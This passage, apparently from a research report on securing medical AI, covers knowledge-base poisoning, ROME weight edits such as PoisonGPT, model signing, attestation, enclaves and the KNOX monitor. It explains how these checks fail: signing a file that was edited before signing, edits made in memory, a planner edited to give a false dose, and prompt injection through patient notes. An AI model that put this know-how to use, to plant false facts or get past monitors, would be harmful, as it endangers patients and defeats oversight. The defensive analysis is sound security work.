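The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with five planted texts per question. Each cell gives the percentage of planted answers, followed by the percentage of correct ones.

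| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 / 10 | 64 / 30 | 66 / 36 |
| RobustRAG | 84 / 12 | 58 / 29 | 56 / 35 |
| InstructRAG | 60 / 7 | 50 / 9 | 45 / 18 |
| Astute RAG | 44 / 39 | 20 / 64 | 23 / 70 |
| TrustRAG | 21 / 45 | 13 / 68 | 14 / 75 |
| ShieldRAG | 14 / 57 | 5 / 77 | 10 / 80 |

Even the best defence let through 5 to 14 per cent of the attacks. Without retrieval, the same model answered 56, 81 and 82 per cent of the questions correctly, about as many as with ShieldRAG under attack. Under heavy poisoning, the defence therefore roughly cancelled the damage, but retrieving records from the store no longer made the model more accurate.

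Each figure is based on only 100 questions. When Wei and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with three different mixtures of planted texts, ShieldRAG let through 17 to 20 per cent, more than the 14 per cent in the table. They also tested an attacker who knew the filter's thresholds and could rewrite the planted texts up to ten times per question. This raised the attacker's success rate from 20 to 27 per cent.

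A stronger model helped only when combined with a defence. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, GPT-4o gave the planted answer to 98 per cent of the HotpotQA questions when undefended and 2 per cent with ShieldRAG.

Success rates can also mislead, because they can hide errors that a defence introduces and count responses that reject a false answer as failures. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without each defence. With one planted text, TrustRAG removed the false answer from 20 of 100 responses and introduced it into 20 others, so a simple text search showed no net benefit. When they read the 40 responses, they found that 16 of the removals were genuine but only 6 of the introductions were. In the other 14 apparent introductions, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

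Two simpler measures did badly in the same study. Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the share of answers endorsing the falsehood from 35 to 61 per cent on HotpotQA. A detector for unusual search scores caught 59 of 60 false answers when there was one planted text but none when there were five, probably because the planted texts no longer stood out.

In other tests, too, defences reduced the risk without removing it. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) summarises a benchmark of 13 poisoning methods and 7 defences in which combined defences did better than single ones but still left some risk. In the medical application that Kearns studied, a redesign that restricted each AI agent's data and tools cut the success rate of knowledge-base poisoning from 31 to 10 per cent. Of the 35 attacks of all types that still succeeded, 32 changed the reported Covid-19 diagnosis. Limited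 permissions could stop an agent from leaking records or misusing a tool, but the agent still had to read the poisoned text to do its job.

### A clean store and an edited model

Han and colleagues warn that an edited model would still misdirect users when the record store is clean. Whether it would depends on how far the model follows retrieved text that contradicts its weights.

The closest experiment is by Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*. They used MEMIT, an editing method related to ROME that can handle many facts at once, to change facts in a model, such as making Michael Jordan a footballer instead of a basketball player. Before the test question, they added a sentence hinting at the original fact, such as one about FIBA, the international basketball federation. The edits worked 90.9 per cent of the time without such a sentence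 and 69.1 per cent of the time with the most distracting kind.

A hint undid some of the edits, but most survived. A drug list gives the correct figure outright, so it might undo more. However, Park and colleagues built an editing method that prepares edits for distracting contexts and helps them survive. They meant it for legitimate corrections, but an attacker could use it too.

Results from Mao and colleagues also suggest that text in the prompt influences a model less than an edit to its weights does. When they supplied false facts to Llama3-8B through examples in the prompt, it adopted them 60.3 per cent of the time, compared with 99.1 per cent after ROME edits. The test did not include prompts that contradicted an edit, though, and a true record might influence a model more than a false one.

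The accuracy of answers to health questions depends on the model as well as the documents it receives. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) describes a benchmark of 920 yes-or-no questions, each with one document that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. In *HealthContradict* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the medical model Meditron3-8B got 91.1 per cent right when it received only the correct document, 8.7 points more than with no document. With only the wrong document, its accuracy fell by 21.6 points. One general-purpose model's accuracy fell by 9.7 points even with the correct document, because it answered "yes" most of the time. These models had ordinary gaps in their knowledge. A false answer could be harder to override with a correct document if the model had been edited to make that answer highly probable.

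Training can also teach a model to ignore what it retrieves. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports a medical model whose training rewarded only correct final answers. With irrelevant text in place of its evidence, the model's accuracy fell by 5.18 points, from 74.56 to 69.38 per cent, so it was answering mostly from its weights. A version also trained to rely on the evidence lost 16.62 points. If the first model's weights had been edited, even a perfect drug list would probably do little to counteract the edit. A hospital could run the same test on its own assistant to learn how much the vetted records influence its answers.

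There is some second-hand evidence from models with corrupted weights. Amplyfi's *Data poisoning the silent threat to medical market intelligence and LLMs*, a software vendor's summary of the *Nature Medicine* study, lists retrieval among the measures that were not enough to stop misinformation from corrupted models. The researchers had corrupted those models by training them on thousands of false articles, a much broader change than a targeted edit. None of these experiments gave a correct medical record to a model with a contrary fact edited into its weights, so Han and colleagues' warning remains plausible but untested.

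Making a model follow the store more closely would weaken an edit, but it has drawbacks. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) found that a version of Llama 3.1 8B checked factual claims with 83.7 per cent accuracy without documents and 77.6 per cent with clean retrieved ones. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that retrieval can also lower performance on medical tasks when the model can already answer correctly without it. A model that always followed the store would also repeat anything an attacker planted there.

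The better defences against planted documents have the opposite weakness, because they check the store against the model's own knowledge. When Wei and colleagues removed this check from ShieldRAG, attack success on Natural Questions rose from 5 to 14 per cent. If the model had been edited to hold the same false fact as a planted document, the check would find that the two agreed. Wei and colleagues did not test that combination.

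A vetted store therefore protects best when few people can write to it and the model reliably follows what it retrieves. Even then, it covers only the facts it contains. The gateway returns a fallback when its search finds nothing relevant, but an assistant that answers anyway relies on its weights, which may have been edited.

When the store does hold the fact, GPT-4o still writes the sentence that the user reads, and Torkian and Zhou acknowledge that nothing automatically checks each claim against the retrieved record. An edited model could write "8 grams" above a link to a page that gives 4, and the link would make the answer look more reliable to anyone who didn't open it. A hospital could reduce this risk by having ordinary software copy the dose from the record into the reply. The model could then no longer change the number, though it could still pick the wrong record.

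## Signed model files and the PoisonGPT demonstration

A hospital with a clean drug list still has to get its model from somewhere, often a public website. In 2023 the security start-up Mithril Security demonstrated how an edited model could reach users this way. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin started with GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They used ROME to change one fact, so that the model's answer for the first man on the moon became Yuri Gagarin. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

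In the PoisonGPT scenario, a school downloads the model to build a history tutor. A student who asks about the moon landing gets the planted answer, but the model answers other questions normally.

Huynh and Hardouin compared the original and the edited model on ToxiGen, a test of how well a model recognises hateful statements, and found that accuracy differed by 0.1 per cent. They concluded that if the original passed a website's screening test, the edited copy would pass too. That is probably right, but ToxiGen doesn't test history, and it is the only benchmark they report results for. The broader tests that Chen and colleagues later ran on edited models are better evidence.

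The attack depended on a user misspelling EleutherAI's name. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators publish under the real name, and it disabled the copy after Mithril Security admitted what it was. An attacker who could alter the genuine file, on the website or on the hospital's disks, would not need a misspelled name.

### How signing works

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. With a public log and a strict loading rule added, the process runs like this:

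1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
4. It records the signature in a public log.
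5. Before loading the model, the hospital's software hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature.
6. If any check fails, the software refuses to load the model.

The hospital has to enforce the last step itself, because the signing tool only reports success or failure. The log is also optional, since a publisher can sign with an ordinary key instead. The log is part of Sigstore, an open-source signing project that lets publishers sign without guarding a long-lived key. The publisher's software proves its identity through an existing login and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate and signature then go into the log. An employee who secretly signed a model in the company's name would therefore leave a trace, but someone at the company has to read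 the log to find it.

An impostor can produce a valid signature. Huynh and Hardouin could have signed their model as "EleuterAI", and every hash would have matched. Sigstore's verification command requires the user to specify the expected signer, so the check would have failed for a hospital that entered EleutherAI's real identity but passed for one that copied the identity from the fake page.

OpenSSF recommends checking a model when its publisher uploads it, when somebody deploys it and when a developer builds another model from it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) calls for a check before every use, because insiders can alter stored files, and cites an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Frequent checks take time, though. Hashing GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor.

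Sentry moves the hashing to the graphics processor. One of its methods, a Merkle tree, splits the model into blocks, hashes them in parallel, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. Gan and Ghodsi measured speeds up to 269 times those of the ordinary method. The check would still miss a change made in memory afterward, a problem that attestation addresses.

The signature must also cover the right files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs the weights but not the templates, which arrange a user's question into the form the model expects. An attacker can then change the system's behaviour without changing the weights. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature when the model runs would stop the attack, but according to the paper, publishers on open model sites rarely do this.

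### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 models it puts on Hugging Face. OpenSSF helped build a prototype that signs models automatically during upload to Kaggle, Google's site for models and data.

The company that signs a model file may not be the one that trained the model. NVIDIA's catalogue shows a "Signed" badge on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature ties the file to NVIDIA's release, so a user would need separate evidence from Meta to check whether the file had changed between Meta's release and NVIDIA's. Automatic signing at upload has the same limit, because an edit made on the author's computer is already in the file when the site signs it.

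Customers also have to check the signatures. NVIDIA's deployment software automatically compares downloaded files with their expected checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure that needs its own tools. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to make sure before they start that nobody has added, removed or modified a file in the local copy. These companies' announcements describe what they sign but not how many customers verify it.

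### Three edits to one file

The toy matrix from the paracetamol example can serve as a tiny model file. The original contains the numbers 1, 0, 0, 1, and the edited version contains 0, 0, 2, 1. For a toy hash, multiply the four numbers by 1, 2, 4 and 8 and add the results:

original: 1×1 + 2×0 + 4×0 + 8×1 = 9

edited: 1×0 + 2×0 + 4×2 + 8×1 = 16

The vendor signs the file by raising its hash to the power of 7, the private key, and keeping the remainder after division by 33. The original file's hash is 9, and 9⁷ leaves a remainder of 15, so the signature is 15. Anyone can check the signature without the private key by cubing it and finding the remainder after division by 33. Here, 15³ is 3,375, which leaves a remainder of 9, so the signature matches the file.

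This is a miniature version of RSA, a common signature method. Real keys use numbers so large that nobody can work out the private key from the public one. It would also be easy here to construct a second file with the same hash, which nobody can do with a real hash function.

| File the hospital receives | Its hash | Signature | Signature cubed, remainder after dividing by 33 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
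| Original | 9 | 15 | 9 | Loads |
| Edited after signing | 16 | 15 | 9 | Refused |
| Edited before signing | 16 | 25 | 16 | Loads |
| Edited and signed by someone with the key | 16 | 25 | 16 | Loads |

If an intruder replaces the file on a download site with one that changes the 15 to a 25, the signature check will fail, because the intruder can't sign the new file without the private key. An intruder who edits the weights in the vendor's training system before release doesn't need the key, because the vendor will sign the altered file as usual. In a similar attack in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network software, before the company signed it, and customers installed it as genuine.

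*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) measured this weakness among AI agents that pass signed instructions to one another. When a malicious line got into the text before signing, the rate of unsafe actions by the open model gpt-oss-20b rose from 11.1 to 63.9 per cent. In all 23 unsafe cases, the signed instructions were already corrupt. The paper concludes that the text must come from an authenticated source, or that somebody must check it before signing.

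The hospital sees exactly the same numbers whether a thief signs the model file with a stolen key or someone edits the file before the vendor signs it. A public log could help the vendor tell the two apart, because the thief's signature would appear as a release that nobody at the vendor had planned. Signing with an ordinary key and no log would leave no such entry.

A valid signature therefore shows only that somebody with the expected key or login approved these exact files, whatever dose they contain.

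### When the hospital changes the model itself

A hospital may fine-tune a downloaded model, as Han and colleagues expect, or compress it to run on a cheaper machine. This compression stores each weight with fewer digits, so 0.7301 might become 0.75. Fine-tuning and compression both produce a file with a different hash, so the vendor's signature no longer matches. A failed signature check therefore doesn't show whether the hospital legitimately fine-tuned the model or an attacker edited it.

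The hospital has to sign the new file with its own key. It should also keep a signed record linking the new hash to the hash of the vendor's file, so that an investigator can trace the new file back to the original. Anyone who edits the weights after the hospital checks the vendor's file but before it signs the new one gets the edit approved, as would an intruder at the vendor who changed the weights before the vendor signed them. The hospital can shorten that period by checking, adapting and signing the file in one automated job that staff can't interrupt.

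Hashing each layer separately preserves part of the link to the vendor's model. Sentry offers this for fine-tuning that changes some layers and freezes the rest. The frozen layers should still match the vendor's hashes, so a ROME edit in one of them would show up, but an edit in a retrained layer would look like part of the training. Some fine-tuning methods avoid the problem by storing their changes in a small separate file called an adapter. The vendor's file then stays intact, and the hospital signs only the adapter.

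Compression usually changes every layer, so hashing each layer separately doesn't help. But simple rounding gives the same result each time if the tool and settings are the same. A second person could therefore repeat the compression of the vendor's file on another machine and check that the hashes match before the hospital signs the compressed file.

### What Han and colleagues proposed for medicine

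Han and colleagues combine hash checks with rules about who may approve a change. An investigator would compare the hash of the original weights, taken from the official site, with the hash of a copy from somewhere else. Han and colleagues also suggest hashing only a subset of the weights, which would be faster but risky, because their own attack rewrites just one matrix in one layer. If the hash covered half the layers, an attacker could put the edit in the other half.

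Their second measure is an "immutable history", a record that nobody can alter, with a new entry for every fine-tuning or update. It would keep the chain of hashes intact through local changes. It could also expose an attacker who reinstalled an old, faulty version whose signature might still be valid.

They would add contracts, which are conditions an update must meet before anyone can install it, such as passing a set of automated medical tests. A certain number of users with clinical backgrounds would also have to verify the model's quality. Spreading approval over several people makes it harder for one insider to get an edit through. But neither the tests nor the clinicians would find a single false dose unless their questions to the model covered that drug.

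Han and colleagues did not build this system, and they acknowledge that it has not been validated at scale. They add that comparing hashes would need a dedicated tracking system and would be a challenge for regulators.

### Tying weights to their training data

A buyer might more easily catch edits made before signing if they could confirm how the developer produced the weights. Retraining the model and comparing the results doesn't work. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) explains that the same code and data can produce different weights each time, and that retraining a large model is expensive. A developer could therefore publish a false or partial account of the training with little risk of discovery.

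Mithril Security's answer is AICert, which it announced in the PoisonGPT article and released in 2024 with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks. AICert records a model's training as it happens. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers, or a virtual version from a cloud provider. Software can add hashes to the chip's registers but can't set them to a value of its choice.

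According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, AICert first rents a cloud machine, and the registers record hashes of the software that starts it. AICert then adds hashes of its server's certificate and the training inputs to the registers, builds a package with those inputs and fine-tunes the model. Millet, in *AICert v1.0*, describes the result as a model card, certified by the chip with its own key, that binds the new weights to the data and code.

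A user's software can check most of the registers automatically. According to Mithril Security, the user has to compare the hashes of the training inputs by hand with those of the data and code the developer claims to have used.

AICert would expose a ROME edit made after the certified training, because the weights would no longer match the card. It would not detect an edit made to the base model before that training, and Han and colleagues warn that such edits can persist in fine-tuned versions. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* states that the tool doesn't inspect data or code for threats, so someone who fine-tuned a model on false dosing pages would get a genuine certificate. The certificate would at least identify the files an inspector should read.

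The prototype was far from ready for hospital use. In July 2024 it covered only fine-tuning, ran only on Microsoft's cloud and needed training data that was publicly available online, which rules out patient records. Aguirre and Millet add that no outsider had audited it and that its robustness was untested. Mithril Security promises no slowdown during training but publishes no timings with that promise. In August 2025, RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* still warned against using AICert in production.

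Two later systems have published measurements. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) replaced the security chip with a training platform that acts as a neutral observer. Developers upload data and settings but can't run their own code. The platform hashes the inputs and outputs and signs a record. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. But these were small jobs on a single consumer graphics card, and hashing a language model would take longer.

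AIBoMGen detected unauthorised changes to every kind of file it recorded. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned data in a valid format would go undetected, and that anyone who stole the platform's signing key could undermine the whole scheme.

*PAL*M* (2026) applies the same hardware approach to large generative models. On Intel and NVIDIA chips, it added less than 11 per cent overhead to common operations. The paper also uses a formal verification tool to confirm that the protocol's guarantees hold against the attackers it defines.

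### Forged and incomplete component lists

AICert and AIBoMGen both produce a version of an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets, software and licence. If a component later turns out to be faulty or poisoned, buyers can check the list to see whether they have it.

Most public models don't come with enough information to complete an AI bill of materials. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and the highest was 68.70. Every bill had the basic identifying fields, but only 38,542 (39 per cent) named any training datasets, and just 211 had a model description with real content.

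Several fields were empty in all or nearly all the lists, possibly because the tool rarely looks for that information in the right place. The scores measure whether a field has an entry, not whether the entry is true, so a developer who named the wrong dataset would score as well as one who named the right one.

A list is easy to forge when developers write the descriptions themselves. The PoisonGPT uploaders could have copied EleutherAI's entire description and omitted only their edit to the model, and nearly every line would have been accurate. Signing the list would protect it from later changes but would not add the missing edit.

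OpenSSF is working with the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, to add details such as data sources and model versions to the signature format. The Coalition's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets tamper-proof records about models as a goal. Unless a system such as AIBoMGen observes the training, those records will still depend on what the developer chooses to enter.

### A gate that can say "not yet"

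Because this evidence is patchy, a hospital needs a rule for models that arrive without it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, March 2026) proposes one. Its "promotion gate" stands between outside sources and the systems where an organisation trains or runs its models. The gate can allow a model, block it, or quarantine it until a person has reviewed it, and it logs the reasons each time.

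The gate first checks the file format, because some formats can run hidden code as soon as a program opens them. It then verifies any signatures and signed claims about the model's training, and scans the files for malicious code. If the organisation has tools that monitor running software, the gate can also use their findings. Such a tool could load a suspicious model in isolation and check whether it tries to contact an outside server.

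Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads a model with no signing identity, in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. The team can ask for a signature or repackage the model in a safer format. If a trial run shows unexpected network traffic, the gate blocks the model.

The gate has no test results yet. Tan and colleagues call their work a position paper and plan an evaluation using compromised software packages, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with hidden triggers. They intend to measure delays, false alarms and coverage, which they define as the share of attack steps that set off at least one rule. False alarms will matter as much as coverage, because a gate that quarantined every unsigned model could score well on coverage but leave staff with a long queue.

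A scan for malicious code would find nothing in a model like PoisonGPT, because its edited weights are ordinary numbers. The model also wouldn't need to contact a server. The missing signature would put it in quarantine, where a reviewer would see a working model with a plausible description. If the same edit had been made before a trusted vendor signed the file, the gate would probably let the model in. Tan and colleagues accept that scanning can't fully detect threats in a model's behaviour, and that some models will need tests designed for their task.

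## Proving which model is running in a hospital's cloud

A signature check verifies the model file before the model loads. The weights may then stay in the machine's memory for weeks. An intruder who changes them there doesn't alter the signed file on the disk, so the next check of that file will pass.

Changing a single bit in memory can make a model much less accurate. Researchers at the University of Toronto tested an attack they developed, called GPUHammer, on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a graphics processor (GPU) used for heavy computing. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* explains that the attack causes electrical interference, which produces errors in parts of the memory the attacker has not accessed. The researchers flipped one bit in the exponent of one of the model's weights. Computers store such a number as digits and a power of two,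 so in a common 16-bit format one flipped exponent bit can turn 0.5 into 32,768. The model's accuracy fell from 80 to 0.1 per cent, according to Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*.

Hospital staff would soon notice a collapse like that, but a change to one dose is harder to spot, and an attacker can make that change in memory too. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes a lab test at the security company Stealthium in which a malicious Python module used ROME to rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory.

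### Measuring a machine from a distance

A hospital that rents computers from a cloud company can't inspect them, but it can rent a machine with an enclave, or trusted execution environment, which the processor isolates from everything else on the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, so the cloud company's operating system should have access only to scrambled data. AMD calls its version SEV-SNP, and Intel calls its TDX. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to GPU memory.

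Isolation alone doesn't tell the hospital what is inside the enclave. For that, the machine measures each component as it loads, by mixing the component's hash into a protected register much like those AICert uses. A toy version multiplies the register by 10, adds the new hash and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Let the firmware, the basic software built into the hardware, have a hash of 5 and the operating system a hash of 7. The original model file from the signing example has a hash of 9:

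firmware: 10×0 + 5 = 5

operating system: 10×5 + 7 = 57

original model: 10×57 + 9 = 579, remainder 94

With the edited model file, whose hash is 16, the last line gives 586, which leaves a remainder of 4. Each result feeds into the next, so different firmware would also change the final number.

The hospital can then check the machine before trusting it with anything:

1. The hospital's software sends the enclave a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
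2. The processor puts the register's value and the random number into a report and signs it with a key that the chip maker has certified.
3. The hospital's software checks the signature and compares the register with the value it expects.
4. If everything matches, it releases the patient's data, or the key that decrypts them, in a form that only this enclave can read.

*How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (Lahiri, 2026) applies the same order to machines on a customer's premises: verify the system, software and AI files, then release data, credentials or models.

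| What happened to the model | Register | Expected value | Patient data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | 94 | Released |
| Edited on disk before loading | 4 | 94 | Withheld |
| Edited in memory after loading | 94 | 94 | Released |
| Edited earlier, then approved by the hospital | 4 | 4 | Released |

If an intruder edits the weights in memory, the register still shows 94 because it records what was loaded. After loading, only the enclave's isolation can keep the weights matching that record.

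### A blueprint for a hospital and a start-up

In November 2025, two Google Cloud employees published a healthcare design based on enclaves in *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (Amanna and Shinde, 2025). Their example involves a start-up, OncoAI, whose model classifies mammograms, and a hospital group, Unity Health, which wants to use it. The hospital group is not allowed to send patient images to a cloud that the start-up controls, and the start-up won't install its model on the hospital group's machines, where somebody could copy it. The design puts the images and the model together in an enclave on Google Cloud that neither organisation nor Google's administrators can look inside.

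A doctor's request first reaches a gatekeeper that checks the login, the second authentication factor and the state of the doctor's device. This part of the design is "zero-trust", meaning no request is trusted just because it comes from inside the network. The application then runs remote attestation on the machine before sending any patient data. The mammogram stays in encrypted storage until the model's software pulls it and the patient's history into the enclave and decrypts both there. Google's tools scan the draft report for personal information that shouldn't be in it, and an audit log records each critical step.

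Amanna and Shinde describe this system but report no prototype, attack tests or timings. They name slower processing, complexity and old hospital software as obstacles. They argue that the system would be effective based on what it might have prevented in past breaches. In the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American payments company, intruders used stolen login details on a portal that reportedly had no second authentication factor. Better login checks and a divided network might well have stopped them, but neither requires an enclave.

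The design also has gaps in its protection against a targeted edit. It allows only signed containers, which are packages of software, but its description doesn't mention hashing the model's weights, which a system can store outside the container. It relies on AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects the main processor's memory, and the description doesn't mention the GPU. The final scan looks for leaked personal data, so it wouldn't catch a false diagnosis.

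These gaps partly reflect the technology's usual purpose. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* defines the goal as keeping users' data, the model, or both confidential. An enclave can keep a patient's record secret while the model misreads it. Amanna and Shinde warn that an instruction hidden in a patient's notes could make the assistant's summary suggest a disease the patient doesn't have. The enclave would protect that note from outsiders but pass it to the model unchanged.

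### Binding the weights and the actions to a signature

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built and measured *KNOX*, a system that addresses more of this problem. They designed it for regulators. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox for testing AI systems before they go on sale, and KNOX would let a regulator check a test run without seeing the developer's weights. The prototype runs on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100.

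KNOX divides the work between two language models. A planner reads the user's request and lists the tool calls needed, such as reading a record and then sending an email. An executor carries out the plan. Only the executor reads web pages, messages and other outside material, so instructions hidden there don't reach the planner. A monitor between the executor and its tools compares each proposed action with the plan and blocks any action that breaks a rule.

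The monitor adds every action and every decision to a chained record. If mᵢ is the hash of entry i and seqᵢ its number in the sequence, then

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ seqᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the values end to end. Deleting, changing or reordering an entry changes the final c. A forger could compute a consistent chain for an invented run, so the hardware signs the final value, together with a hash of the record's branching structure. One signature covers the whole run.

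The record includes a hash of each model's weights. A regulator compares this hash with that of the model the developer claims to have used. The Google Cloud blueprint does not include this step. KNOX computes the hash only once, at the start, so it also depends on the enclave to keep the weights unchanged.

The monitor applies four guards:

- The trajectory guard allows a tool call only if the tool, its inputs and its place in the sequence exactly match the plan.
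- The system call guard limits what the executor can ask of the operating system, such as opening a file or starting a program. KNOX derives these permissions from each plan, so a task that needs no network access gets none.
- The stop guard halts the run after a timeout, at a resource limit or on an outside signal.
- The regulation guard asks another language model, the judge, whether European or American privacy law permits a disclosure. The judge considers the sender, recipient, patient, type of information and reason. A hospital's scheduling agent might be allowed to send lab results to an insurer for payment but not to a marketing company.

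### What the tests of KNOX measured

Duddu and colleagues tested the guards on 400 cases involving simulated versions of 40 services, including Gmail, Slack and the telehealth provider Teladoc. The simulated tools returned placeholder data. They ran the tests with three different open models as the executor, each with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

The trajectory and stop guards blocked every forbidden action and allowed every permitted one. This is not very surprising, because an exact comparison with the plan must reject anything that differs from it. Guarding system calls was harder, because a compromised tool can contact the operating system directly, where the monitor cannot detect it. In a set of 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74 per cent of violations, while the monitor combined with limits in the operating system stopped 100 per cent.

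The judge was less reliable. It blocked all the unlawful disclosures by two of the executors but only 81.8 per cent of those by Gemma-3-12B. It also wrongly blocked 4 to 10 per cent of lawful disclosures, depending on the executor. The Gemma result contradicts Duddu and colleagues' conclusion that the monitor "prevents any deviation across all models and workloads".

Together, the four guards added 0.023 to 0.083 per cent to the running time with one agent and at most 0.419 per cent with several. The hardware signature took about 4 milliseconds. These figures exclude the initial hashing of the weights and the overhead of the enclave itself, which Duddu and colleagues estimate at under 7 per cent from earlier benchmarks.

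The exact plan would be restrictive in a hospital. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant to look up a patient's kidney function and enter a suitable dose. The planner can't specify the dose until the executor has read the test result, so a strict comparison would block the entry. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX may block harmless actions, since a regulator can use the share of blocked actions to judge whether a system is ready. They also acknowledge that the hardware signature doesn't prove that the operating system's limits were in force, and leave this to future work.

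KNOX does not defend against an edited model either. Duddu and colleagues assume that the models come from trusted sources and that the attacker can alter only outside material. Suppose somebody had edited the planner to give the 8-gram limit for paracetamol, and a doctor asked it to enter the maximum dose in a chart. The planner could write 8 grams into the plan. The trajectory guard would then allow that entry and block an executor that tried to enter 4 grams.

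The judge might not help, because it is a second copy of the planner's model, Qwen3.5-9B. An attacker who altered the model file before it was copied could corrupt both. A hospital that adopted the design could use a judge from a different developer.

### How a trusted host can change the answers

On 29 October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published research on what happens when the machine running a model is compromised. Its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a demonstration with NVIDIA of how such a compromise could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it.

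A Taiwanese news story by 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, reports that researchers remotely altered a model's weights and raised its estimated probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another result, a tampered model generated advice for a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. The attacks can take less than a minute, and users see no sign of them. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings.

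The mistake was to trust the host, the computer on which the model runs. Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026) quotes a report by Eclypsium that lists software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices among the parts that control a running model. The host's operating system and drivers are the easiest target. According to the passage quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), any component with enough privilege can alter the weights or the system prompt in memory after the usual verification. Eclypsium calls the difference between the verified file and the running model an "integrity gap".

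Most servers have a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely. An earlier Eclypsium page, *securing supply chains for genai models and hardware*, warns that an attacker could put a lasting backdoor in this controller's firmware on NVIDIA's DGX servers and so control all the software on the machine, including language models.

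An attestation report that covers only the model file isn't enough, because the file in Eclypsium's scenario is genuine and its hash would match. The hospital also needs evidence about the firmware and the operating system, or an enclave that keeps them away from the model's memory. 何 reports NVIDIA's reply that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block them. The news story does not describe a break-in to an enclave, so on this evidence the research supports using enclaves, on the GPU as well as the main processor, more than it counts against attestation. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the warning because it sells tools that check firmware and hardware. However, a hospital that checks signatures and then runs the model on an ordinary cloud machine is exposed to this attack.

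An enclave wouldn't stop the malicious Python module in Stealthium's test if the module ran inside the enclave with the model. If the module arrived as part of the approved software, the expected measurement would include it. Stojaczyk and Tinoco monitor the GPU instead. Their sensor traces each program launched there back to the Python code that started it, and they are working on detecting changes to the weights. Stealthium sells the sensor and ran the test in its own lab.

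### Trusting the chip maker and the cloud company

The hospital accepts an attestation report because Intel, AMD or NVIDIA vouches for the key that signed it. Physical attacks on the hardware can defeat enclaves, although Amanna and Shinde write that enclaves keep them out. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports on TEE.fail, a cheap and fairly simple attack that defeats the latest protections from all three companies. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard. If an attack of this kind revealed the key that signs reports, the attacker could produce a valid report for any software.

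KNOX does not cover attacks that need physical access, and Duddu and colleagues concede that its guarantees will hold against recent physical attacks only once chip makers add defences. In a public cloud, the people who can reach the motherboard work for the provider or its contractors. A hospital that uses an enclave to guard against the provider's administrators therefore still relies on the provider's locks and staff checks.

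The hospital also can't set up this protection alone. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of language models offered as cloud services and found that every cryptographic or hardware mechanism for protecting customers against the provider required the provider's cooperation. The problem is worse with a reseller, because the customer has no built-in way to tell whether the service runs the advertised model.

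Zhou and colleagues express what the customer is owed as a condition. Let M* be the model in the contract, S the service that actually answers, and x any request the customer might send. Then

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

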